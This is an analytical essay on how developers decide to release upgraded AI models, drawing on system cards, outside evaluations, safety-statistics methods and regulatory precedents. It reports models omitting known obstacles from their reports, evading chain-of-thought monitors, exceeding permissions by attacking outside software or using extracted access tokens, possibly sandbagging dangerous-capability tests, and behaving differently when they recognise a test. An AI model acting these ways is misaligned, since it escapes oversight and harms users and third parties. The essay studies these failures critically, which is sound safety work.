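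The regressions appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which was published the same day and covers both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. One, mentioned in the first section, is that both models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The card discusses this in a section called "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is anything that gets in the way of finishing a job. In passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI reports that both models were about level with GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment evaluations, particularly those of work as an agent.

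When an AI agent doesn't report a problem it ran into, the omission can be hard to spot in otherwise good work. An agent that can't open one of three sales files might build a forecast from the other two and deliver it without mentioning the third. The spreadsheet could be accurate for the files it used, follow the company's template and earn a high mark from anyone who didn't know that a file had been left out. Better presentation may make the omission more dangerous, because people often take a polished document as a sign of careful work.

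Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its refusals) also declined. OpenAI noticed this before release and adjusted where the models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz considers the problem partly mitigated.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a more detailed account of one such decline. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, received early access to the model on 26 October. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. SecureBio tested several variants, including one without the biological classifiers, which showed how the model behaved on its own. On a benchmark of requests for help in evading screening, an early variant without these classifiers rarely refused, whereas earlier models that SecureBio had tested the same way, including GPT-6 Astra,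 had refused more often.

SecureBio reported this on 30 October. On 6 November OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that task, and it released the model publicly eleven days later. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so users would probably not have got this help even if nobody had noticed the problem. But OpenAI would have released the model with one of its two protections largely missing in that area, so any weakness in the other, the classifiers, would have mattered much more.

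This is about as good an outcome as a developer can hope for. SecureBio could recognise the regression because it had the predecessor's results on the same test, and OpenAI had left enough time to act on the finding. But the fix has been tested mainly on the test that revealed the fault. A model that now refuses every request on one benchmark may still be easier to persuade elsewhere, and finding out would take further tests.

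Another gain in ability was a loss for safety. OpenAI watches its models partly by having monitors read their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out while it works. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring. Mowshowitz thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. A developer that merely counted improvements in capability would treat this result as a reason to release the model.

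A lower score can be just as hard to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biological tests. These tests measure dangerous knowledge, so the developer might welcome a decline that would count as a regression in most other skills. But the decline may not be real. Sequitur Research, which ran its own evaluation, found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, and the card does report more signs of such recognition than in GPT-6 Astra. Differences between the tests could also explain the disagreement.

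He also warns against being reassured by alignment scores that match GPT-6 Astra's. He argues that as models become more capable, the tests become more misleading and keeping a model aligned becomes harder, so a matching score means the developer is falling behind. The claim that alignment becomes harder seems right for agents. If a model works alone for longer and with access to more systems, each lapse can do more damage, so the rate of lapses has to fall just to keep the total harm the same. It is harder to know whether the tests became more misleading between September and November.

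### What counted as a reason to stop

The evidence and the outcome differed in all three decisions:

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported gains | Good offline results, approval in the A/B test | Less "laziness" on difficult tasks | Professional and scientific work, at lower cost |
| Reported losses | Candour with users | Staying within scope, honest reporting | Reporting of obstacles, resistance to jailbreaks, ease of monitoring |
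| Evidence of the losses before the decision | Some testers' impressions | Internal tests | Internal tests and outside testers |
| Decision | Released, then withdrawn within days | Withheld | Adjusted, then released with the losses disclosed |

The two decisions differed most in the kind of evidence OpenAI had. In 2025, the people with doubts had only half noticed the fault and couldn't name it, and it wasn't on the list of things that could stop a launch. By 2026, dishonesty towards users was on that list and OpenAI had tests for it. The risk had also changed, from a chatbot influencing people's decisions through flattery to an agent exceeding its permission and acting directly on their files and accounts. OpenAI therefore had more reason to be cautious, so a more cautious attitude doesn't fully explain the second decision.

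The third decision is harder to reconcile with the second. In September, poor reporting to users was one of two stated grounds for withholding a model. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though its own tests had found it worse than GPT-6 Astra at one part of reporting. Overstepping permission may have been the more serious problem, and GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have done that about as much as its predecessor. The decline in reporting may also have been smaller this time. A less flattering explanation is that the gains were larger and withholding a second flagship model in a row would have been very expensive. The public evidence fits all of these explanations, because OpenAI's commitment of May 2025 lists deception as a reason to block a release but sets no threshold for it.

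OpenAI couldn't sensibly have promised to block every regression. Almost any large upgrade will fail at some tasks the old model could do, and in the worked example a developer who refused to accept the 40 losses would also deny users the 90 gains. GPT-6 Astra presumably fails to mention obstacles sometimes too, so keeping it in use would not have fully avoided the fault. Disclosing the weakness also lets customers adapt, for example by checking the logs or having their agents list every file they failed to open. That works only if the people who use the model hear about the weakness, and few of them will read a system card.

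Taken literally, then, premise 3 is nearly always false, and a developer needs a version it can test. In a non-inferiority trial, medical researchers decide in advance how much worse than the existing treatment a new one may be on some outcome, then try to rule out a larger loss. A developer could do the same for each behaviour that matters. Suppose the predecessor omits a known obstacle in 4% of jobs, and the developer will accept up to 5% from its replacement. If the two models are equally good, the developer needs roughly 4,750 test jobs per model for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger increase at the usual one-sided 5% level. With 200 jobs per model, it might well find no significant difference, but that would be poor evidence that the new model was no worse.

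Setting the limit before the results come in also makes it harder to excuse a fault afterwards on the grounds that the model is otherwise so good. It can't help with faults that nobody is measuring, as was the case with sycophancy in April 2025. To catch those, a developer still needs testers who know the old model well enough to notice a difference and have enough time to work out what it is.

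## Whether being safer than the predecessor is safe enough

Premise 4 makes the predecessor the standard of safety. Written out, the reasoning is that people accepted the old system's risk, that the new system's risk is no greater, and that the new risk is therefore acceptable. If $A$ is the most risk that would be acceptable, the claim is

$$R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{old}} \le A$$

If a new system is no riskier than its predecessor, and the predecessor's risk was acceptable, then the new system's risk is acceptable too. But each premise needs its own evidence. Safety tests that compare the two systems can support only the first. The developer must also show that the old risk was acceptable, and releasing the old system and hearing few complaints is not enough to show this.

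### Where regulators reason the same way

Most moderate-risk medical devices in the United States reach the market after the manufacturer shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must supply evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, generally need their own evidence of safety and effectiveness.

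Since December 2022, US law has also let manufacturers get planned changes authorised in advance, which suits AI devices that they retrain. The manufacturer's change-control plan describes the intended changes and how it will test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. An update that stays within the plan needs no new application. A chatbot developer would struggle to write such a plan, because it often doesn't know what its next model will be able to do.

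French law requires a new metro, tram or similar system to be at least as safe overall, for passengers, staff and third parties, as existing systems that do a comparable job. The rule is called GAME, from *globalement au moins équivalent* ("overall at least equivalent"). Because it concerns overall safety, a driverless metro can introduce a new hazard if it removes a larger one. EU railway rules also allow comparison with a reference system, but the reference must have proved acceptably safe in use, must still qualify for approval today, and must operate in similar conditions.

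The closest precedent for AI is the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Companies sign the Code voluntarily and can use it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The chapter lets these providers do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. They must make the comparison separately for each large-scale risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

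The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must know its design, abilities and safeguards well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
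- The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin or a minor gain that doesn't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards is likely to raise the risk materially.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

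Under the Code's condition on benchmarks, clearly beating a predecessor at something dangerous is a reason to assess the model afresh, not an argument for releasing it. GPT-6 Astra far outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn software flaws into attacks, so it could hardly have qualified as "similarly safe" on cyberattacks. Even when a model does qualify, the developer gains little. It can skip outside evaluation of that risk and needn't publish a summary of its report, but it still has to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

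### Fewer failures can do more harm

A comparison of failure rates is not yet a comparison of risk. Over a given period, the harm to expect from a system is

$$H = N \times p \times s$$

where $N$ is how many times people use it, $p$ is the chance of a harmful failure each time, and $s$ is the average harm from a failure. If an upgrade halves $p$ while $s$ rises fivefold, expected harm is 2.5 times what it was. The failure rate would have to fall by 80% just to keep the harm level.

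Severity can rise because users give a better agent bigger jobs and more access, and because a more capable agent can do more damage when it goes wrong. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a test of the second possibility by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 of computing, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168.

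The Institute noted many caveats, including that the models ran without their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The result doesn't give a value for $s$, but it makes it hard to assume that $s$ stayed the same from one version to the next. It also supports Mowshowitz's warning about GPT-6.2 Astra, whose alignment scores roughly matched its predecessor's even though it can break into a network in about a third of the time.

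An average can also hide a change in the kind of failure. Suppose the old system causes 100 minor failures a week, each doing one unit of harm, and one serious failure that does 1,000. The new system halves the minor failures and doubles the serious ones. Total failures fall from 101 to 52, but total harm rises from 1,100 units to 2,050. A developer therefore has to estimate the harm from each kind of failure separately and add up the results.

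### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In its largest comparison, OpenAI replayed the same 54,218 tasks from employees' past use of Codex with each model. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. In one such case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it extracted a secret access token and used it to read Slack messages.

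Sol received 73 flags at level 3 and Astra 34. If the flags are independent, the difference is about 3.8 standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. Most other comparisons also favoured Astra:

| What the test counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3, replayed Codex tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Flags at level 1 or 2, same tasks | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Looking for a way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
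| Attacking test infrastructure outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Unintended harmful outcomes in simulated workplaces, default settings | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Falsifying data labels (Apollo Research) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completing an unrequested attack on outside software (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The fourth row is the test that OpenAI cited in its launch announcement, here at maximum reasoning effort.

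AISI's result suggests the opposite. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated security challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident, then counted how often a model attacked software projects outside the challenge. The exact rates in the table come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which also reports that GPT-5.5, an older model, never completed such an attack.

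The wording of the instructions explains more of the disagreement than the Institute's decision to switch off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks. OpenAI also ran its test of attacks on outside infrastructure without production safeguards, so the missing classifiers alone don't explain the disagreement. In the ten scenarios where Astra had strayed most often in early testing, it completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it completed an attack in 4 of 49.

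Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82% of its runs on those ten scenarios, while neither older model ever asked. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it took this as permission. So even within one test, Astra was more likely than its predecessor to ask for permission but worse at holding back.

The researchers' main doubt is whether Astra behaved differently because it had noticed it was in a simulation. It commented on this more often than the older models did, which could account for part of the increase. But Astra also attacked targets it had earlier called probably real, and some of the flaws it reported in the simulation didn't exist. In an earlier version of the test, quoted in OpenAI's system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The Institute then made the simulation more realistic, and the rate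 for the same model more than doubled.

The essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that OpenAI trained away particular faults without fixing their underlying cause. Its evidence is that misbehavior disappeared in the test of attacks on outside infrastructure but fell only two- or threefold in realistic work. Uneven gains are not very surprising, though, because tests differ in difficulty. The essay also claims that low-severity flags were about as common in both models, which doesn't match the card's current figures. Astra also did better on the tests that OpenAI built after its training had ended, including the one with warnings, so at least some of its restraint carried over to new situations, though AISI's result suggests that it didn't carry over to all of them.

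Which verdict matters more depends on how often real work resembles each test. Suppose a share $f$ of tasks resembles the Institute's scenarios and the rest resembles ordinary Codex work, and count each kind of failure as equally bad. Astra then fails more often overall when

$$f(29.2 - 6.3) > (1-f)(0.135 - 0.063)$$

which is true once $f$ passes about 0.3%, or one task in 320. If a completed attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary level-3 failure, one task in about 3,200 is enough. This is only an illustration, because the two tests count different things and OpenAI's classifiers should block many such attacks in practice. Still, whether Astra is the safer model turns on a quantity that neither test measured.

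The monitor may also have missed more of Astra's failures than Sol's, which would account for some of the fall in flags. OpenAI identified misalignment in the replayed tasks from each model's chain of thought, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. To cancel the whole gain, the monitor would have had to catch Astra's failures less than half as often as it caught Sol's. That seems unlikely, since OpenAI saw evasion mainly when it instructed the model to evade, but the true improvement could well be smaller than 53%. For similar reasons, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* questions whether some of Astra's apparently better-aligned behaviour is good news.

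Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had shown such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol, so stated suspicion doesn't explain the gain. Apollo, which had three days for testing, saw signs of suspicion in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on reasoning effort. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

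### Safety scores that rise with ability

A safety score can improve without any work on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' results on safety benchmarks with a general measure of capability derived from ordinary benchmarks. Many of the safety scores rose closely with capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could therefore present a general gain in capability as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to. Some safety scores worsened as capability rose, because more capable models also had more potentially dangerous knowledge. The models in the study are now old, so these correlations may have changed.

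Safety gains that come from greater ability are real, since a model that misreads fewer requests will delete fewer files by mistake. But the same ability can also raise $s$, which is a problem for premise 4 because a developer that looks only at the safety score will miss the increase in $s$. The developer may also think it has two independent reasons for release, a higher benchmark score and a higher safety score, when both come from one improvement.

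A model that can solve the assigned problem has no need to cheat, so a more capable model might look better behaved because it succeeds more often. OpenAI's test of attacks on outside infrastructure allows a rough check for this, since OpenAI chose extremely hard problems and Astra solved only 1.3% of them. In nearly all the runs where it failed, Astra still left the forbidden target alone, so greater ability to do the task can't explain its restraint.

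In AISI's test, greater ability counted against the newer model, because models sometimes used up their budget before completing an attack they had begun. Sol's 6.3% may therefore reflect a lack of skill as well as a lack of willingness. Estimating how much harm a model would do requires the completion rate, but finding out whether its alignment got worse also requires comparing how often each model started an attack.

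### Whether the old risk was acceptable

The doubts so far have concerned the left-hand inequality, but the right-hand one can fail gradually, through a series of releases that each look reasonable. If every version is allowed to be 5% riskier than the one before, perhaps because testers can't detect so small a difference, the system could be $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$ times as risky after ten versions. The non-inferiority test in the previous section allowed the rate of unreported obstacles to be one percentage point above the predecessor's 4%. If every later version gets the same allowance, the tenth could pass while leaving out obstacles in 14% of jobs, a drift that medical statisticians call biocreep.

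The usual remedy is to compare every version with the same fixed reference. US medical device law does this for change-control plans. If a manufacturer updates a device under such a plan, only the version regulators originally cleared can serve as a predicate, the existing device with which a new one is compared. For AI models, a fixed reference goes out of date quickly. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with a chatbot from 2024 would reveal little about how safely Astra works alone for hours, because the chatbot could not do that. A developer can instead set a fixed limit, for example that the model may fail to report obstacles in no more than 5% of jobs, whatever the last version's rate was.

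The original baseline may also have been unsafe, or its safety may be unknown. When the US began to regulate medical devices comprehensively in 1976, it allowed thousands that were already on sale to serve as predicates, though nobody had systematically reviewed their safety. A manufacturer could show that a new device was equivalent to one of these without anyone having shown that either was safe. The EU's Code has a similar gap, because a model on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference without a full assessment. The developer only needs to have no reasonable grounds for thinking the model's risks are unacceptable, and a developer that has looked less closely will have fewer such grounds.

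A developer may know little about the model it uses as a standard, as the case of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. OpenAI wrote several of the tests in the table when Sol was already in use, and only then found that Sol looked for a way around a warning in 64% of runs on one of them. The faults also appeared outside simulations. In the summer of 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its security tests had acted against real people and organisations. In 10 of the test's 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 involved Sol with its cyber classifiers off.

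Nobody had shown that Sol's rate was tolerable, so halving it doesn't show that the new rate is. At 0.063%, a million tasks like those OpenAI replayed would produce about 630 level-3 failures. That number might be acceptable given the work done, or it might be far too high, and a comparison with Sol can't settle which.

It also matters who accepted the old risk. Users can loosely be said to accept it by continuing to use the product. But when an agent attacks a software project, the volunteer who maintains that project may never have used the product. The French rule deals with this by counting harm to third parties, which a developer misses if it judges a model by its users' satisfaction.

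### Why developers compare anyway

A good practical defence of premise 4 is that there is often no absolute standard to replace it. There is no agreed figure for how many level-3 failures per million tasks society should tolerate, and a safety team that won't release anything until there is one will keep the old model in use for a long time. If the new model would do the same work for the same people with less expected harm, keeping the old one is hard to defend on safety grounds, however bad both may be.

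Relative risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. When both models get the same tasks, many measurement errors affect them equally. If a monitor misses half of each model's failures, both estimated failure rates will be half the true ones, but their ratio will be correct. This is why OpenAI replayed old tasks instead of comparing the two models' records in ordinary use, where people would have given them different work. The advantage disappears if the monitor misses a larger share of one model's failures than the other's, as it may have done with Astra.

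The defence works best when the new model is used only for the jobs the old one did, but upgrades are often used for more. A developer that sells a new model for longer and less supervised jobs adds risk that the old model did not carry. The developer should then compare the new model's risk with the risk of leaving those jobs as they are today, whether a human employee does them or no one does.

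A comparison with the predecessor should also cover whole products, including their safeguards. AISI tested Astra's own tendencies, but customers get the model along with classifiers and a monitor that OpenAI extended to all of Astra's external work with tools. A worse-behaved model with stronger safeguards could be the safer product. Souly and colleagues conclude that sandboxing and monitoring matter more when the model's own restraint is uncertain. But the case for release then depends on how well the safeguards work, so the developer has to test them too, including what happens when one fails.

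A comparison is more useful for stopping a release than for approving one. If a new model is clearly more dangerous than its predecessor in the same uses, the developer has a reason to hold it back even without agreement on $A$, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on roughly those grounds. If the new model is safer, the developer still has to ask whether it is safe enough. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI did this by measuring the model's cyber abilities against a fixed threshold in its own policy. The model crossed that threshold, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before release even though it considered the model better aligned than Sol.

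## What tests before release can show about use by millions

Premise 5 is that test results will hold among millions of users. For common behaviour, they usually do. If a model makes a certain mistake in one conversation out of 1,000, a test of 10,000 conversations will almost certainly contain several examples. But accurate results can still mislead a developer, either because a failure is too rare to appear in the test or because the model behaves differently in tests than in use.

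### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a model fails in a share $p$ of conversations, and a developer runs $n$ independent test conversations of the same kinds that users have. The chance that none of them contains a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that a clean test leaves open, at the 95% level, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

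If a test of 10,000 conversations finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. For a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users who each have one conversation a week, that rate would mean 360,000 failures a week. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations would occur 12,000 times a week, and a test of 10,000 conversations would miss it about nine times out of ten.

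The developer would need 3.6 million failure-free conversations to bring the bound down to 1,000 failures a week. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1,600. Ruling out more than one failure a week would take 3.6 billion failure-free conversations, which is three weeks of the chatbot's entire traffic.

The safety team that wants another month would gain less than it might hope from more tests of this kind. If it ran 10,000 conversations in the first week and 40,000 more in the extra month, the upper bound would fall from 360,000 failures a week to 72,000. It would probably do better to focus on situations where a serious failure is most likely, although those results would not give a failure rate for ordinary use.

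The rule also assumes that the developer recognises every failure it sees. If an automated grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, 3.6 million conversations produce 3,600 false alarms that someone has to read. The conversations must also be independent. Testing 10,000 variations on 100 prompts gives little evidence about how the system handles other prompts.

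### The same limit in aircraft and cars

Aircraft software poses the same problem, which two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, examined in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software that could bring down an aircraft is typically required to fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers at once.

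They also rejected the popular shortcut of having separate teams write the same program and running the versions side by side. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a million runs. But experiments had found that separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, and confirming independence at such low rates takes as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid. AI developers face a similar difficulty when they combine a model's trained refusals with a separate classifier. About 3,000 trials of each without a failure would support a bound of one failure in 1,000 for each. Without assuming independence, supporting a bound of one in a million for the combination would take about three million trials of the two together, again without a failure.

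Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if engineers begin with no strong view about a program's reliability, and it then runs for some period without failing, it has only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. For the chatbot in the example, that next period would be 10,000 conversations, which it would have in about five seconds.

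Even odds are too pessimistic for most upgrades, because the developer already knows something, such as how the predecessor behaved. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all the other kinds of evidence, including good engineering practice, would help make up for the missing tests but would not be enough for the most demanding requirements.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. The American rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

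Chatbots are much easier to test than cars, since a developer can run millions of conversations in parallel and nobody dies if one goes badly. Testing enough to show that there would be fewer than 1,000 failures a week is therefore expensive but possible. But developers release new versions several times a year, and the testing has to start again for each one. And for a failure that should never happen, such as real help with a weapon that could kill thousands, no feasible number of tests without a failure is enough to rule it out.

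### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail test doesn't measure how likely a model is to fail. Suppose a model refuses two dangerous requests in a test. It would refuse the first every time but comply with the second once in 200 attempts. Both refusals count as passes, so the result doesn't show the risk from the second request.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Anthropic, use near misses to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. For each test prompt they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour on a given try. Most of the danger comes from the few prompts where this probability is highest, and a larger set of prompts tends to include worse ones. The forecast therefore depends on how quickly the highest probability rises as the number of prompts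 grows.

The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of this share often follows a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest-scoring prompts in the test. To forecast the worst prompt among 100,000, they extend the line to the score that only one prompt in 100,000 should exceed, then convert that score back into a probability.

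The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, so they could make a forecast from a small sample and check it against a larger one. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the models and sample sizes in that experiment, 72% of forecasts were that close. Underestimates are the dangerous errors here, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

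The forecasts' average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. These errors are in estimates of very small probabilities, which matter when a billion people use a system.

A developer also needs to know the chance of at least one failure across all the prompts, even if no single prompt is likely to cause one. For $n$ prompts sent once each, it is

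$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Jones and colleagues found that this total risk can be high even when each prompt's probability is low. Someone who keeps asking will eventually get the answer without a clever prompt.

In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one exact harmful answer, which they could calculate with little computation from the model's word probabilities. This measure misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled full answers and looked for a key term. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most effective prompt would work on more than half of tries. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to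 multiple-choice questions under different instructions. Those forecasts were off by five percentage points on average, but a model's answers to such questions may not reliably predict what it does with real tools.

The method assumes that the test prompts resemble those users will send, and that people seeking harmful answers don't adapt to the model's replies, though in practice they do adapt. It also assumes that the worst prompts follow the straight line, which is fitted to only ten points. The developer also has to name the unwanted behaviour beforehand, so a forecast of dangerous chemistry answers would not have revealed that GPT-4o had become overly flattering.

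The researchers checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in scale, so their argument that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot seems too confident. Going from 1,000 test prompts to 1.2 billion conversations is more than a millionfold increase, and a line that stays straight over the first thousandfold may bend later. The method is better suited to warning a developer that a clean test probably missed problems than to certifying that it didn't.

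### Models that recognise a test

A larger test doesn't help if the model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers can look for it by asking a separate copy of the model whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. They can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. A broader measure is how often the model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

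Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied all three measures to OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

| Source of the transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
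| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The first column shows how easy ordinary tests are to spot. The model that sorted the transcripts relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. It mistook real conversations for tests mainly when people were trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

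But a model that can recognise a test when asked isn't necessarily thinking about it while it works. On AIME, GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about grading, although nearly every transcript was recognisable as a test. Recognising the test also matters less there, since a model that knows it is sitting a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems. The high figures for the scheming tests are more troubling because those tests are meant to show how a model chooses to behave.

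Other models show the same thing at different rates. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, openly remarked on being tested in about 13% of cases, far more than earlier Claude models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. It wrote to one automated auditor that it thought it was being tested and would prefer both sides to be honest about it. Apollo Research saw so much talk of testing from Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment, according to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

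Such percentages can be compared only within the same round of tests. Forkast reports that Apollo found spoken awareness in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples and 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. In a later round, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's figure was 27.7% for GPT-5.5 and 41.1% for Astra at the same reasoning effort.

Awareness of being tested then rose again in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to its system card. Mowshowitz infers that unless OpenAI changes course, later versions will always know when they are being tested. That goes further than the line he quotes from the card, which reports an increase without giving a rate, and the earlier fall between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that an increase isn't inevitable. His warning that a model can recognise a test without saying so is better supported, since all the figures based on written reasoning are minimums.

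### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers found that patterns of activity inside the model representing concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training, and that these patterns became active in a staged scenario meant to tempt the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed the patterns, the model mentioned being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more.

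Because the researchers changed the model's internal activity and left the scenario alone, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be, but suppressing the patterns might also have disturbed something else. Transformer also reports that the model remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models even with the patterns suppressed, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of ethical principles, without any intent to deceive. The motive makes little difference to a release decision, because the good behaviour may be absent in ordinary use if nothing there provides the reminder.

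Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), researchers at Apollo and OpenAI, write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Williams and colleagues found that when GPT-5.2 reasoned about being tested or graded, this seemed to affect its decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. However, they relied on another model to interpret the reasoning, and its interpretation can't establish what caused a decision.

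Tests can also overstate the danger. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. The UK's AI Security Institute was unsure whether this explained the supply-chain attacks it saw in GPT-6 Astra.

An upgrade can even appear safer merely because it recognises tests more often. Suppose both the old and new models misbehave in 2% of tasks when they think the task is real and in 0.2% when they suspect a test. If the old model suspects a test 10% of the time during testing, its measured rate is

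$$0.1 \times 0.2\% + 0.9 \times 2\% = 1.82\%$$

If the new model treats half the test prompts as likely tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1.1%. The developer would report a 40% fall even though users would see no change.

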